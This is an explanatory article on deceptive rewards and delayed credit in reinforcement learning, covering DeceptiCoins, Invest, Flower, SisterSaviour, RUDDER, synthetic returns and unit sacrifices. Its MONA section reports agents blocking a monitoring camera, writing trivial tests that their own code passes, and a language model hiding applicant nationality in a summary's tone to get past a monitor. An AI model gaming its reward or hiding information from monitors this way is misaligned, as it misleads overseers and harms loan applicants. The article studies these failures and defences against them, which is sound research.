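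Green and colleagues had 26 agents play Butterflies 100 times each and measured which events were associated with winning. Opening cocoons was strongly associated with losing. Adrienctx, a former competition winner, caught butterflies as fast as it could, and Green and colleagues describe its behaviour as in near perfect alignment with what the game rewards, which they measured by wins. A standard tree-search agent let more cocoons open and caught more butterflies, which they think was probably because it was slower at catching them.

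A high score in Butterflies can therefore come from clumsy play, and a low one from an agent that puts winning first. The fast agent is behaving as intended if the designer wants wins, and the score is then a flawed proxy. If the designer wants points, the agent has failed, but not necessarily because it was misled. Many competition agents judge positions by their own rules, and one that places a large value on winning was never maximising the score alone.

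DeceptiZelda has the same problem, since the near exit is a safe win. The risky route may not earn more points on average either. If a lost game scores zero, and ignoring points for killing spiders, trying for the ten-point exit is better than taking the two-point near exit only for an agent that survives the spiders more than one time in five. A weak player that leaves by the near exit has judged its chances correctly, like the beginner at the corridor's side door.

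The first DeceptiCoins level is the cleanest test in the three games. Both paths lead to a win, so even an agent that ranks wins above points should take the path worth more points. In 244 of the 360 runs, the agent didn't take that path.

### A deep learner and groups of learners

Planners can try out a path in the simulator before they commit to it. Bontrager and colleagues wanted to know how an agent without a simulator would do, so in 2019 they trained a deep reinforcement learner on four of the games. They used A2C, short for advantage actor-critic. One part of its neural network, the actor, chooses actions from the pixels on the screen. Another part, the critic, estimates the value V of each state. With the settings they used, the agent looks at five steps at a time and calculates

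advantage = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + γ³r₄ + γ⁴r₅ + γ⁵V(state after five steps) − V(starting state)

A positive advantage means the moves earned more reward than the critic predicted, and the actor becomes more likely to repeat them. In DeceptiCoins, an untrained agent tends to reach the nearest coin first. That coin gives a positive advantage, so the agent goes that way more often and takes the other path less. The critic's estimate of the other path is then based on very few visits, most of which earned no points.

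Bontrager and colleagues trained five agents per level from different random starting points, for five million frames each. Earlier trials of 20 million frames had shown that the agents usually settled on a strategy within two million. The three levels were larger and larger versions of the same choice between two paths, without the piranhas of the 2018 levels. This table compares the average scores with those of three planners:

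| Agent | Small level | Medium level | Large level |
|---|---|---|---|
| A2C (learner) | 5.0 | 3.79 | 2.0 |
| YBCriber | 5.0 | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| Return42 | 5.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Greedy Search | 5.0 | 3.0 | 1.23 |

A2C learned the better path on the small level, took several times longer to find it on the medium level, and settled on the worse path on the large level. Early in training on the large level, the agent moved back and forth between the paths, apparently trying to collect all the coins without having learned that a wall would shut it in. The available points hardly changed between levels, so the distance to the better coins probably made the reward deceptive for A2C.

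Bontrager and colleagues describe the weakness as a lack of hierarchical understanding. A person makes one decision, left or right, whereas the agent has to choose a long series of separate moves. An agent that could treat a whole path as a single action would have only two options to compare.

Agents can also pool their experience. Nisioti, Mahaut and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Social Network Structure Shapes Innovation*, using their own version of the first DeceptiCoins level, where the left path was worth 2 points and the right path 5. Their system, SAPIENS, trains a group of deep Q-network agents, which estimate the return from each action and store past moves in a memory. Each agent plays its own copy of the game and sends samples of its memory to the agents it is connected to. The paper compared groups of 6, 10 and 20 agents.

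Groups in which each agent shared with only some of the others found the better path at every group size. When all 20 agents shared with one another, the group found the better path early in training but later settled on the poorer one. Nisioti and colleagues conclude that too much sharing is harmful because every memory fills up with the same easy coin. The amount sent at a time also mattered, since in a further test the fully connected group did well when its agents shared small batches after every episode.

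Small groups that shared nothing got stuck in about half of the trials, and larger ones did better. Better learning isn't needed to explain this, because a group succeeds if any one member finds the path. If a group of six independent agents succeeds half the time, a group of 20 such agents would succeed about nine times in ten.

In the same experiments, A2C failed at every group size, although Bontrager and colleagues' A2C agents had averaged 5.0 on the small level. Nisioti and colleagues cite the earlier paper for the same failure, but it occurred on the large level. They also tuned A2C on a different task and used a version of the game limited to 14 steps, and either could explain the difference. They call these experiments preliminary. The comparison between groups is more informative because the reward stayed the same, and whether the agents found the better path depended on how they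 shared experience.

### Are sophisticated agents easier to deceive?

Anderson and colleagues argue that agents become more susceptible to certain deceptions as they become more sophisticated. A better agent exploits typical features of games, so a game without those features will mislead it. They support this with the "no free lunch" theorem, which states that all search algorithms perform equally well averaged over every possible problem, so an agent that gains on some problems must lose on others. As further evidence, they note that the competition leaders fell in rank.

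The theorem is weak support, because "every possible problem" includes vast numbers of patternless ones that nobody would build. Losses on those problems could offset all of an agent's gains, and the agent could still be better at every game in the study. The change in rankings is also ambiguous, since the competition ranks agents by wins first, while the study mostly set a minimum score.

The study's own results suggest the opposite. Depth-first search, one of the simplest methods, had no rational runs out of 110. Iterative deepening, which repeats that search to increasing depths, had three, best-first search had 16, and IceLab had 64. In the repeat experiment, portfolio agents, which choose between several algorithms to suit each game, took four of the top six places. Anderson's thesis suggests that combining methods may give some protection against deception.

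The narrower claim that a particular shortcut creates a particular weakness holds up better. Two agents with respectable results elsewhere had no rational runs on WaferThinMints, and Anderson and colleagues think these agents had generalised from the harmless mints. Bontrager and colleagues make the same point about learners, which have no simulator for foreseeing harm and must generalise from experience. But a shortcut that fails in one game can still make an agent harder to mislead overall. Anderson, who watched a person play through the competition's games, writes that people sometimes fall for the traps but quickly learn to avoid them.

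## Investments and other delayed returns

In Invest, another game from the same set as DeceptiCoins, the player has to give up points before it can gain more, whereas taking the longer path in DeceptiCoins doesn't require giving up anything it already holds. The player starts without points, collects a few coins and can then walk onto one of three bankers. The banker takes some of the points, disappears, and returns after a fixed delay with more points than it took. The game lasts 1,500 steps, or ticks, according to Anderson's thesis. Bontrager and colleagues define the best strategy as investing with every banker as often as possible.

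As in the corridor game, an agent can fail to invest for two reasons. A low γ can make the investment a loss even for a perfect learner. Or the investment is worth making, but the agent never connects the payout to a move it made dozens of ticks earlier. A higher γ fixes only the first problem, since the second is one of credit assignment.

### What each banker is worth

If an investment costs C points and returns P points after n ticks, its value at the moment of investing is

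value = −C + γⁿ × P

It breaks even when γ = (C/P)^(1/n). With the terms of the 2019 version of the game, the three bankers come out like this:

| Banker | Takes | Returns | Delay in ticks | Profit in points | Value at γ = 0.99 | Break-even γ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Green | 3 | 5 | 30 | 2 | +0.70 | 0.983 |
| Red | 7 | 15 | 60 | 8 | +1.21 | 0.987 |
| Blue | 5 | 10 | 90 | 5 | −0.95 | 0.992 |

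With γ at 0.99, a perfect learner would use Green and Red but refuse Blue, even though Blue doubles the money invested. The scoreboard has no discount, so refusing Blue lowers the final score. Over the whole game, a player who could reinvest the instant a banker returned would make 100 points from Green, 200 from Red and 80 from Blue. A perfect learner would therefore miss about a fifth of the available profit because of the discount alone.

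The break-even values are so close together that a perfect learner should refuse all three bankers at 0.98 and accept all three at 0.995. A designer who thinks of both numbers as "nearly 1" might not expect the choice between them to decide whether the agent invests.

### Discounting and clipping in the 2019 study

Bontrager and colleagues don't report the γ they used for A2C, their deep reinforcement learner. They report using the default settings of the version in OpenAI Baselines, a public collection of reinforcement learning code. The default γ is 0.99 in *def learn()*, a copy of that code. The agents acted on every tick, so one step of discounting was one tick of the game and the values in the table apply directly.

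The most likely value of γ is 0.99, but the researchers evidently changed at least one of the code's defaults, so they may have changed this one too. The default learning rate is 0.0007 and shrinks during training, while the 2019 paper reports a constant rate of 0.007. An earlier paper by an overlapping team, *Illuminating Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning through Procedural Level Generation* (Justesen, Khalifa and colleagues, 2018), reports the same constant rate and also leaves out γ.

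A second setting, reward clipping, could have mattered more. Researchers who train agents on Atari games often clip each reward to its sign, so that every gain counts as +1 and every loss as −1. This lets the same learning settings work for games with very different scores. In Invest, clipping would turn Green's −3 followed by +5 into −1 followed by +1, which is worth −0.26 at γ = 0.99, and no γ below 1 would make any of the three bankers profitable. Arjona-Medina, Gillhofer and colleagues (2018), in *RUDDER*, avoided this problem in their Atari experiments by dividing each reward by the largest one so far, which keeps the ratio between a small loss and a large gain.

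Bontrager and colleagues used the setup developed for Atari but don't mention clipping. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning for General Video Game AI*, Rodriguez Torrado, Bontrager and colleagues (2018) connected these games to the Baselines code and expected its Atari-tuned defaults to carry over, but they don't mention clipping either. All five agents ended up repeatedly investing with Green, which would have lost reward if clipping had been on, so it was probably off.

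### Dropping the bankers one by one

The untrained agent scored fairly well by accident, because it wandered into all three bankers. Its score then fell as it learned to avoid them, first Blue, then Red and finally Green. Later in training it rediscovered Green and invested there regularly, but it never went back to the other two.

The early decline makes sense, because the loss of points falls inside A2C's five-step window and the payout comes long after it. The payout can affect the update for investing only through the critic's estimates of the states in between, which are poor at the start of training. Green's payout comes about six windows after the investment, Red's 12 and Blue's 18.

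The agent dropped the bankers in order of delay, starting with the longest. The size of the investment doesn't explain this order, since Red takes the most points but the agent dropped Blue first. Discounting explains only part of it. If γ was 0.99, the agent was right to refuse Blue, but a Red investment was worth more to it than a Green one. Green returns points sooner, so if the player always reinvests immediately, the two have almost the same discounted value over a long game, about 2.7 each. But the player can invest with both at once, so by ignoring Red the agent gave up about half of the value available under its own reward, which is a failure of credit assignment.

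The agent settled on a strange strategy. After investing with Green, it ran to a corner on the far right and waited. When Green reappeared, the agent ran back, invested again and returned to its corner. Some agents always chose the top corner and others the bottom one. Waiting next to Green would have let them reinvest sooner.

Bontrager and colleagues call this a superstition. They suppose that the agent happened to be in the corner when an early payout arrived. Afterwards it always invested and went to the corner, so it had little chance to learn that only the investment mattered. They compare this with B. F. Skinner's 1948 experiment, in which a machine fed pigeons at regular intervals whatever they did, and the birds developed elaborate movements as if these brought the food.

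They also offer a more practical explanation, that the walk to the corner takes about as long as Green's delay. The agent's only input is the screen, and once Green has left, the empty banker's square looks the same with 25 ticks to go as with five. The network that Justesen and colleagues describe for the same setup has three convolutional layers and one fully connected layer, with no component that tracks elapsed time. The agent's position can serve as a clock that lets the critic predict when the points will come. Bontrager and colleagues think the agent might have learned to use the slower bankers too on a larger board, which would follow from the clock explanation but not from superstition alone.

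The table gives average scores over about 150 games on Invest and on Flower, a second game about delay.

| Agent | Invest | Flower |
|---|---|---|
| A2C (learner) | 69.6 | 228.86 |
| Return42 | 190.12 | 329.73 |
| A* search | 17.53 | 604.99 |
| YBCriber | 10.91 | 300.73 |
| NovelTS | 4.8 | 298.51 |
| Tree search (sample MCTS) | 3.5 | 392.73 |
| Greedy Search | 1.0 | 6.83 |

A2C came second on Invest, well ahead of five of the six planners. If its whole score had come from Green's two-point profits, it would have made about 35 investments, or one every 43 ticks. Green needs 30 ticks, and the trips to the corner account for much of the other 13. Even the best planner, Return42, earned only about half the 380 points that instant reinvestment would bring.

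The planners had faced an easier version in 2018, when Green returned 8 points instead of 5. A negative score lost the game, and Anderson and colleagues counted a run as rational if the agent invested any amount successfully without losing. Agents met this standard in 124 of 360 runs. Ten of the 36 agents met it every time and 18 never did, including YoloBot, one of the usual competition leaders.

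These figures may not be reliable for individual agents. In the repeat experiment, best-first search and an agent called bladerunner both fell from 10 successes out of 10 to 0 out of 20, while another called SJA86 rose from 0 out of 10 to 16 out of 20. Chance can't plausibly explain differences that large, so the game, the agents or the scoring probably changed between the two experiments.

### Flower, where practice lowered the score

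In Flower, a seed is worth nothing at first and grows into a flower worth ten points. The player collects it by walking over it, and a new seed starts to grow when the player leaves the square. The best strategy is to leave each flower alone until it is fully grown.

A2C's score rose at first, as it learned where the flowers were. It then found a circuit through all of them and got faster at running it, until the flowers no longer had time to grow. Its score fell, and according to Anderson it ended far below where it had started. A2C averaged 228.86, lower than every planner except Greedy Search. Bontrager and colleagues suspect that some of the planners did better only because they, like the untrained agent, collected flowers slowly.

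Picking a flower early can waste growth because flowers in this game grow in stages. If a player picks a flower just before its next stage, the flower resets and the growth so far is lost. If flowers instead gained one point every ten ticks, a player would get ten points per 100 ticks whether they picked the flower once or ten times.

This makes Flower a different problem from Invest. The points arrive at the moment of picking, so the agent can easily tell which action earned them. Learning that the flower would have been worth more if the agent had stayed away for the previous minute is much harder. A flower's value depends on the agent's speed, and the agent formed its estimates when it was slower. Anderson notes that during learning, the score in Invest drops and then recovers, while the score in Flower peaks early and then declines.

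Reward clipping would explain the Flower result without any failure of learning. A one-point bud and a ten-point flower would both count as +1, so the fastest possible circuit would be optimal. However, the same researchers trained both games with the same setup, and the repeated investments with Green suggest that clipping was off.

### Moving credit back in time

The simplest response to a long delay is to raise γ. At 0.999, a Blue investment is worth +4.1. But a higher γ also adds every unrelated reward in between to the return, which makes it harder to tell what any one action contributed. It doesn't shorten the chain of estimates either. Arjona-Medina and colleagues prove that learners that pass value back step by step, as A2C's critic does, can need exponentially more updates as the delay grows.

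Their method, RUDDER, moves the reward itself. A neural network with a memory watches the episode and predicts, after every step, what the final return will be. The reward for each step is then the change in that prediction:

new reward for step t = prediction after step t − prediction before step t

Suppose the network predicts a final score of 40 just before the player steps onto Blue. If it has learned that Blue gives −5 at first and +10 later, it predicts 45 just afterwards. The player receives the +5 difference immediately, in place of the original −5 and +10. A correction at the end of the episode makes up for any prediction error, so each episode's total reward, and therefore the best policy, stays the same.

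That guarantee assumes γ = 1, which all the paper's experiments use. With γ at 0.99, bringing Blue's profit forward by 90 ticks would turn a losing investment into a winning one. This is an improvement if the designer cares about the final score, but it changes the return the agent pursues.

One of the test tasks in the RUDDER paper is almost a pure investment. The agent makes 20 moves on a grid, and only the first two matter. If it goes up and then right, it loses 50 points immediately and gains 150 at the end. Any other opening earns 50 points immediately and nothing later. RUDDER learned the better opening faster than every other method tested, and its lead grew exponentially with the length of the delay.

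The results on Atari games are more modest. Arjona-Medina and colleagues trained a standard learner with and without RUDDER on 52 games. The version with RUDDER had the higher final score on 29 games and the plain version on 23, a split that chance could easily produce. On four games that the researchers chose for their delayed rewards (Bowling, Solaris, Venture and Seaquest), RUDDER improved the scores considerably. They concede that it may not help where rewards are prompt, that its memory network performs poorly on very long episodes, and that prediction errors can create spurious rewards. Later methods divide the return in different ways. *Episodic Return Decomposition by Difference of Implicitly Assigned Sub-Trajectory Reward* (2023) describes one that spreads it evenly over all the steps.

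Raposo, Ritter and colleagues (2021), in *Synthetic Returns for Long-Term Credit Assignment*, link earlier states directly to later rewards. The agent stores every state of the current episode and learns to predict each reward from two things, the present state and a sum of contributions from past states:

predicted reward now = b(present state) + g(present state) × sum of c(past state)

Here b is the part of the reward predicted from the present state alone, c is how much each past state contributed, and g is a gate between 0 and 1 that determines whether past contributions matter now. Once the agent has learned c, it gives itself c(state) as an extra reward, called a synthetic return, whenever it enters a state. The agent therefore gets a reward for a useful step immediately, even if the real reward comes much later.

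One test of synthetic returns used a task called Key-to-Door. The agent first has 15 steps to pick up a key, which earns no points. It then spends 60 steps in another room collecting apples worth one point each, and finally reaches a door that gives five points if it has the key. An ordinary agent learned to collect the apples but not to pick up the key consistently. An agent given extra reward through synthetic returns learned to do both, and that extra reward spiked when it picked up the key.

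In another test, the agent had to catch 20 falling balls but received all its points at the end. The ordinary agent averaged 13 catches and needed a discount factor (γ) of 0.99 to do that well. The agent with synthetic returns caught all 20 with γ at 0.90, because moving the credit earlier made the higher discount factor unnecessary.

The most striking result was on Atari Skiing, where the penalties for missed gates arrive only at the end of the run. The ordinary agent failed to learn the game, but with synthetic returns it reached human performance in fewer than 1.5 billion steps, compared with 43.5 billion for Agent57, the previous record holder. Both figures come from the best runs, and Raposo and colleagues report that their method's results varied a lot between random starting points and settings. On Skiing they also switched off the game's own rewards, so the agent trained only on its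 learned estimates. Those estimates are a proxy reward, and the agent has nothing else to correct its behaviour if they are wrong.

Methods based on prediction could be wrong in the way that Invest exposed. Raposo and colleagues point out that when several states predict the same reward, nothing determines which of them gets the credit. If an agent always goes to the corner after investing, it has no data on one without the other, so the method might reward going to the corner. To tell the two apart, the agent has to try investing without going to the corner.

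### Credit within a language-model agent's work

Agents built on language models face a severe form of the same problem. In *Self-Credit* (2026), the agent reasons, acts and reads the result over many turns, then earns a reward of 1 or 0 for its final answer. A common training method, GRPO, has the model attempt the same task several times and reinforces the attempts that did better than the others. Each attempt gets a single grade, so if an agent makes ten useless searches and one good one before it answers correctly, training reinforces all eleven.

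*TRACE* (2026) rewards each tool call, such as a search, by how much it changes the estimated chance of success, much as RUDDER does. It also keeps the check of the final answer. Training curves show that agents start improving earlier and finish learning sooner. *Hindsight Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) instead has the language model revise its estimate of each step's value once the outcome of the attempt is known.

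Credit estimates for single steps are noisier than a grade for the whole attempt. *Granularity-Adaptive Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) mixes the two, setting the proportions for each step according to how low a probability the model gave its own response. This produced the highest average success rate of the methods compared on two standard tests, ALFWorld and WebShop, though the models were fairly small, at 1.5 and 7 billion parameters.

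*Co-Evolution of Policy and Internal Reward for Language Agents* (2026) reviews this line of work and concludes that a reward for the outcome alone is too coarse for long tasks. It also observes that most of the methods mainly redistribute an external reward. If that reward is wrong, they will help the agent learn the wrong behaviour faster.

### Exploits that take an investment

An exploit can have the same structure as an investment, with an early step that earns no reward or loses some and a later step that brings the payoff. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) calls this multi-step reward hacking and defines it as an undesired strategy that earns a high return and needs at least two steps, none of which is enough alone.

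Their simplest example is a small grid world where the agent should push one box into a hole. A camera monitors the hole, and the episode ends when it detects a box going in. The agent earns 1 point for each box and loses 0.01 points for each step. If it first blocks the camera's view, it can push in both boxes. With a limit of 50 steps, it then earns at least 1.5 points, while the intended behaviour always earns less than 1, so the reward favours using some steps to block the camera first.

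Lowering γ would discourage the exploit, but it would equally discourage legitimate investments with the same point losses and delays, because the discount depends only on when points arrive.

Farquhar and colleagues, a team at Google DeepMind, therefore shorten the horizon and put human judgement in place of the missing foresight. They call the method myopic optimization with non-myopic approval, or MONA. Where an ordinary agent maximises its expected return, a MONA agent maximises

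immediate reward + approval

where approval is an overseer's estimate of how much the action will help later on. The overseer gives it without observing what the action led to. In Invest, the agent would lose three points by stepping onto Green, but an overseer who knew the terms could add five points of approval, and the agent would invest. It would have no need to trace the payout back to its cause. It would also have no incentive to set up a later reward by a route the overseer didn't understand.

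The researchers trained ordinary and MONA agents with the same rewards in three settings. In the first, a language model wrote tests for a programming task and then wrote code to pass them. Another model graded whether the tests were correct, but not whether they were thorough. The ordinary agent learned to write correct but trivial tests that its code could easily pass. It scored higher than the MONA agent on its own tests but lower on a separate set of good tests.

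In the second setting, a model rewrote a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then decided on the loan from the rewritten text alone. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the right answer, and a monitor penalised any mention of it. The ordinary agent learned to hide nationality in the tone of its summary. For a Welsh applicant with an income of $61,468 and expenses of $61,113, it described the debt-to-income ratio as very low. When the researchers changed only the nationality, to English, it stressed how little disposable income remained. The MONA agent got about the best score possible without using nationality.

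In one experiment the researchers accidentally reversed the sign of the penalty, so the monitor rewarded mentions of nationality, but the ordinary agent still hid it. They think the model already tended to avoid the subject before training. The hidden code was real, but the penalty may not have caused it.

The camera world experiments varied how many steps ahead the agent optimised. With perfect approval, an agent that looked one step ahead did the task as intended, while agents with long horizons blocked the camera. With noisy approval, agents with the shortest horizons could no longer solve the task, but agents with a range of intermediate horizons still solved it without cheating.

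### What a short horizon costs

MONA keeps an agent from learning strategies that its overseer can't foresee, whether good or bad. Farquhar and colleagues write that AlphaGo's Move 37 would have been difficult, if not impossible, to learn with MONA, because human experts at first took it for a blunder. Giving up such moves in Go would bring no benefit, since winning is the goal. MONA is worth using only where the reward may be wrong and people can't reliably catch the consequences. In January 2025 Farquhar and colleagues advised against using it on the systems of the time and recommended closer monitoring instead. Agents have become far more capable since then, so that advice may no longer hold.

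The method does not prevent exploits that fit into one step. In the programming task, the agent could still write code that recognises each test and returns the expected answer. The designer has to choose steps small enough for the overseer to judge, and for a very capable agent the steps may need to be very small.

How well MONA works also depends on where the approval comes from. Approval can be based on results, for example by letting a fixed copy of the model finish the task and seeing how well it does. When Farquhar and colleagues tried this with the loans, the agent learned to write summaries whose tone swayed the fixed copy, and nationality affected the decisions again. If approval follows outcomes closely enough, MONA becomes ordinary reinforcement learning again. An overseer who doesn't use outcomes must instead predict which steps will help, which is much of the difficulty in a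 game like NetHack.

*Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) replaced the perfect overseer of the camera world with a learned one. In the original data, the ordinary agent cheated in 91.5% of episodes, while the MONA agent with perfect approval never cheated and did the task as intended in 99.9%. With the best learned overseer, Heath's agent also never cheated, but it did the task as intended in only 11.9% of episodes. It had trained for 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiments. Because it rarely got even one box into the hole, it had little chance to discover the trick with two, so the absence of cheating is weak evidence that learned approval is safe. The short training may also explain most of the low success rate.

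## Sacrificing and rescuing units

A sacrifice means giving up something that counts toward the score to get a better result. For example, a chess player may give up a knight to open a path to the enemy king. Unlike an investment, such as those in Invest, a sacrifice isn't repaid in kind, so the score reflects a benefit only if the result improves and the score counts that result.

Anderson uses the word more broadly, for any situation where the agent has to do worse before it can do better. That includes Invest and games where the player spends points on better equipment.

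Suppose that losing a unit costs c points, winning the game pays W points, and giving up the unit raises the chance of winning from p to q. Ignoring the discount, the sacrifice raises the expected score if

(q − p) × W > c

If the unit is worth 3 points and a win is worth 10, the sacrifice has to add more than 30 percentage points to the chance of winning. If a win is worth 100, it has to add more than 3 percentage points. If the score doesn't count the result, no sacrifice is worth making. A designer who sets the point values of a unit and a win therefore also decides how readily the agent will sacrifice units.

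### Captures and checkmate

In their textbook *Reinforcement Learning: An Introduction*, Sutton and Barto (2018) give the example of a chess program that takes pieces but loses the game. They would reward the program only for winning, not for captures or other subgoals such as controlling the centre of the board.

Players commonly value a pawn at 1 point, a knight or bishop at 3, a rook at 5 and a queen at 9, so each side starts with 39 points in pieces besides its king. Suppose a designer rewards an agent for captures at these values and adds 10 points for checkmate. An agent that captures 5 points in pieces and then gives checkmate scores 15, while one that captures 30 points and then loses scores 30. Making a win worth 40 would put every win above every loss, at least if no pawn becomes a queen. But the agent would still gain by delaying checkmate to capture more pieces.

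This scheme also gives no penalty for losing pieces, so trading a queen for a pawn earns a point. Subtracting the same values for lost pieces corrects this, but a queen sacrifice then loses 9 points immediately. Since a win is worth 10, the sacrifice has to raise the chance of winning by 90 percentage points to break even.

AlphaZero, which DeepMind introduced in 2017, avoided these problems by learning from results alone. It played against itself and received 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. It became known for freely giving up pawns and pieces for an advantage that appeared many moves later. This fits Sutton and Barto's argument, although it doesn't show that a reward for captures would have prevented the sacrifices.

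The mistake is using the piece count as a reward, because the agent then treats it as the goal. Chess programs counted pieces long before AlphaZero, but as an estimate of who was likely to win. Later results could correct that estimate, so the programs would still give up a queen if their search found a forced checkmate.

An outcome reward works in chess partly because of self-play. A beginner playing a copy of itself faces an equally weak opponent, so some of its first games end in checkmate and it has wins and losses to learn from. NetHack has no such opponent, and its dungeon is as dangerous for a beginner as for an expert.

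Dharna and colleagues report a larger sacrifice in Diplomacy, a board game in which players control European powers before the First World War. Diplodocus, an agent that Meta introduced in 2022, was playing England in a version without negotiation. It abandoned its entire homeland, so it could no longer build new units. Later it fought its way back in and finished in an extremely strong position. The account, by the expert player Markus Zijlstra, describes a single game, so it shows that the agent would make such a sacrifice but not that it was the best move.

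Dharna and colleagues say these agents play this way because they maximise their average result, while people tend to protect themselves against the worst case. Zijlstra thinks experienced players could probably improve their average by copying one of Diplodocus's risky openings, but hates the idea of throwing away a game that would otherwise have gone well. A designer who shares that feeling wants something the average score doesn't measure.

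### Decoys in StarCraft

*The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge* (2019) presents a set of small battles in the strategy game StarCraft II. A separate agent controls each unit and sees only what is near that unit. On one map, Corridor, six Zealots face 24 Zerglings. A Zealot is much stronger than a Zergling, but six lose to 24 in an open fight. The designers suggested holding a narrow passage, where the enemy's numbers would matter less.

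A team trained in *Off-Policy Correction For Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2021) found a different solution by splitting into two groups. The stronger group hid in a corner, where it easily beat the few enemies that came near. The other group, one or two Zealots, drew most of the Zerglings to the opposite side and died. The Zerglings then moved to the far end of the map and waited, where the hidden group attacked from behind and killed them one by one.

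A unit can draw the enemy away without dying. In *S2RL* (2022), one Zealot on the same map led most of the Zerglings away and kept moving so that they couldn't hit it. In *Multiagent Bidirectionally-Coordinated Nets* (2017), four units took turns drawing the fire of a single large enemy while the others shot at it. All three accounts describe example battles, so they don't show how often the teams used these tactics.

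According to *MUTE* (2026), the agents in this benchmark share a reward for damaging and eliminating enemies, plus 200 points for winning the battle. That description includes no penalty for losing a unit, so a team that sacrifices a unit as a decoy loses only the damage that unit would otherwise have done.

A designer who wants fewer casualties might add a survival bonus of b points for each unit alive at the end. Suppose the team loses two of its six units if a decoy plan succeeds and all six if it fails. It can instead hide until time runs out and lose none. Ignoring points for damage, a decoy plan that works with probability p has an expected score of p × (200 + 4b), and hiding scores 6b.

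| Chance that the decoy plan works | Hiding scores more if the bonus per unit is above |
|---|---|
| 100% | 100 |
| 50% | 25 |
| 10% | 3.6 |

With a bonus of 10 points per unit, a team that has mastered the decoy scores 240 by using it and only 60 by hiding. But a team of beginners that succeeds with the decoy one time in ten expects 24 points from trying it and 60 from hiding. If it learns to hide, it stops practising the decoy, so the bonus has made the reward deceptive even though the decoy is still the best policy. If the bonus exceeds 100 points per unit, hiding becomes the best policy even for a team that executes the decoy perfectly.

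Subtracting b points for each death would have the same effect, because every total would fall by 6b. A bonus for each step that a unit stays alive is easier to get wrong, since small amounts add up. At 0.2 points per unit per step, six units that hide for 400 steps earn 480 points, while a team that wins after 100 steps earns at most 320.

### Rewards that arrive after a unit's death

A learner can also fail to learn a sacrifice even when the score rewards it. If each unit learns only from its own experience, the decoy gets no credit for the win, because its experience ends when it dies and the points come later. *On the Use and Misuse of Absorbing States in Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (Cohen, Teng and colleagues, 2021) calls this the posthumous credit assignment problem. If the team wins 50 steps after the decoy's death and γ is 0.99, the win is worth about 121 points to the team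 at the moment of death, but the decoy's own record ends there with no reward.

The usual solution is to keep the dead unit in an absorbing state, a placeholder in which its actions do nothing, until the battle ends. The later reward can then be credited to the decision that led to the death. This works in principle, but the neural network has to learn to ignore the placeholders. Cohen and colleagues tested how hard that is by training networks to average up to ten numbers, with a fixed filler value in place of any that were missing. The more fillers there could be, the more training examples an ordinary network needed. A network with an attention layer, which can leave out the fillers, learned faster.

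Their own method, MA-POCA, therefore gives the critic information about living units only. The critic predicts the return of the whole group, including the part that arrives after a unit has died. The method then compares the action that a unit took with everything it might have done:

advantage = predicted group return − average predicted group return over the unit's possible actions

The average weights each action by how likely the unit is to choose it. Suppose the critic predicts 160 points for the group if a Zealot lures the enemy away and 20 if it stays, and the Zealot currently lures one time in ten. The average is 34, so luring has an advantage of +126 and staying has one of −14. Training therefore makes luring more likely, even though the Zealot dies before the group wins.

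On tasks where units could appear or die during an episode, MA-POCA did significantly better than the methods Cohen and colleagues compared it with. The critic still has to learn that deaths can lead to wins, so the units must first make a few successful sacrifices by chance.

### Rewards that weight losses more heavily

Some designers weight losses more heavily than gains because they want a careful agent. This especially affects sacrifices, since the loss is certain and the gain isn't. Suppose giving up a unit loses 3 points and brings an even chance of gaining 8. On average, the sacrifice gains 1 point. If the designer doubles all losses, the sacrifice loses 2 points on average, so the agent should refuse it.

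*MiniHedgemony*, a student project at Stanford by Wang and Soatto, tried this in a two-player, 20-turn war game, simplified from one that the RAND Corporation made for defence planners. When agents trained by self-play on the game's own scoring, later versions consistently beat earlier ones over about 50 generations. Wang and Soatto then tried one reward that penalised bad outcomes more heavily and another that penalised actions. Under these rewards the agents often played passively, and many games ran out of time. In some failed runs, both sides learned to preserve their scores instead of fighting. Wang and Soatto suggest that the game already rewarded caution and the extra penalties rewarded it again.

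This is weak evidence that the rewards caused the passivity. Wang and Soatto planned to compare playing styles only for rewards under which later versions of the agent reliably beat earlier ones, and neither altered reward met that condition. The agents may have been passive partly because they hadn't learned to play. Training in this game was also fragile. One version of the learning method collapsed and recovered only partially until the researchers limited how fast the policy could change.

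### SisterSaviour

In SisterSaviour, from the same set of games as DeceptiCoins, the player must give up a few points to rescue hostages. The level contains three hostages and a scorpion that chases the player and is immune to attack at first. The player can kill each hostage for two points or rescue it for one. The player can defeat the scorpion only after rescuing all three, so killing even one hostage makes it impossible to win.

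Anderson and colleagues value the scorpion at 14 points and define a rational run as one that reaches 20. Three rescues and one scorpion would then total only 17, so no run could reach 20 by the route they describe. Anderson's thesis values the scorpion at 17 points, which brings the total to 20. Some runs did reach 20, so the thesis probably has the right number.

| What the player does | Points | Result |
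|---|---|---|
| Kills all three hostages | 6 | Loss |
| Rescues two and kills one | 4 | Loss |
| Rescues all three, then dies | 3 | Loss |
| Rescues all three and defeats the scorpion | 20 | Win |

Rescuing every hostage gives up three points compared with killing them all, so it has the higher expected score if the player then beats the scorpion more than 18% of the time. A beginner that chooses at random for the second and third hostages needs a higher win rate. Rescuing the first hostage leads to a winnable fight only one time in four, and the beginner would need to win more than 24% of those winnable fights to make up for the point it gave up. An agent that looks only one step ahead kills every hostage.

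Only 14 of the 360 runs met the standard, and they came from four of the 36 agents. In the repeat experiment, 32 of 500 runs met it, 12 of them by the tree-search agent NovTea. IceLab, which came first overall in both experiments, never succeeded at SisterSaviour. Depth-first search, which had failed on every level in the first experiment, succeeded three times out of 20.

These counts don't show how many agents killed hostages, because an agent that rescued all three and then lost to the scorpion also missed the standard. The game tests both whether an agent gives up the easy points and whether it can fight.

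Anderson's thesis adds an experiment with ensemble agents, in which several algorithms with different aims, such as exploring the level or raising the score, each recommend an action. In a comparison with the framework's sample agents, only ensembles won any games of SisterSaviour. An algorithm that aims to explore doesn't pursue the extra point for a killing, which may have helped.

### A moral test or a greed trap

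Anderson and colleagues write that they wanted to give the agent a moral choice, but they also list the game as a greed trap. The thesis calls it a greed trap presented as a moral dilemma and names the video game BioShock as its inspiration.

For the agents in these experiments, it is only a greed trap. They choose actions based on the game's rules and points, so they would play the same way if the designers replaced the hostages with crates.

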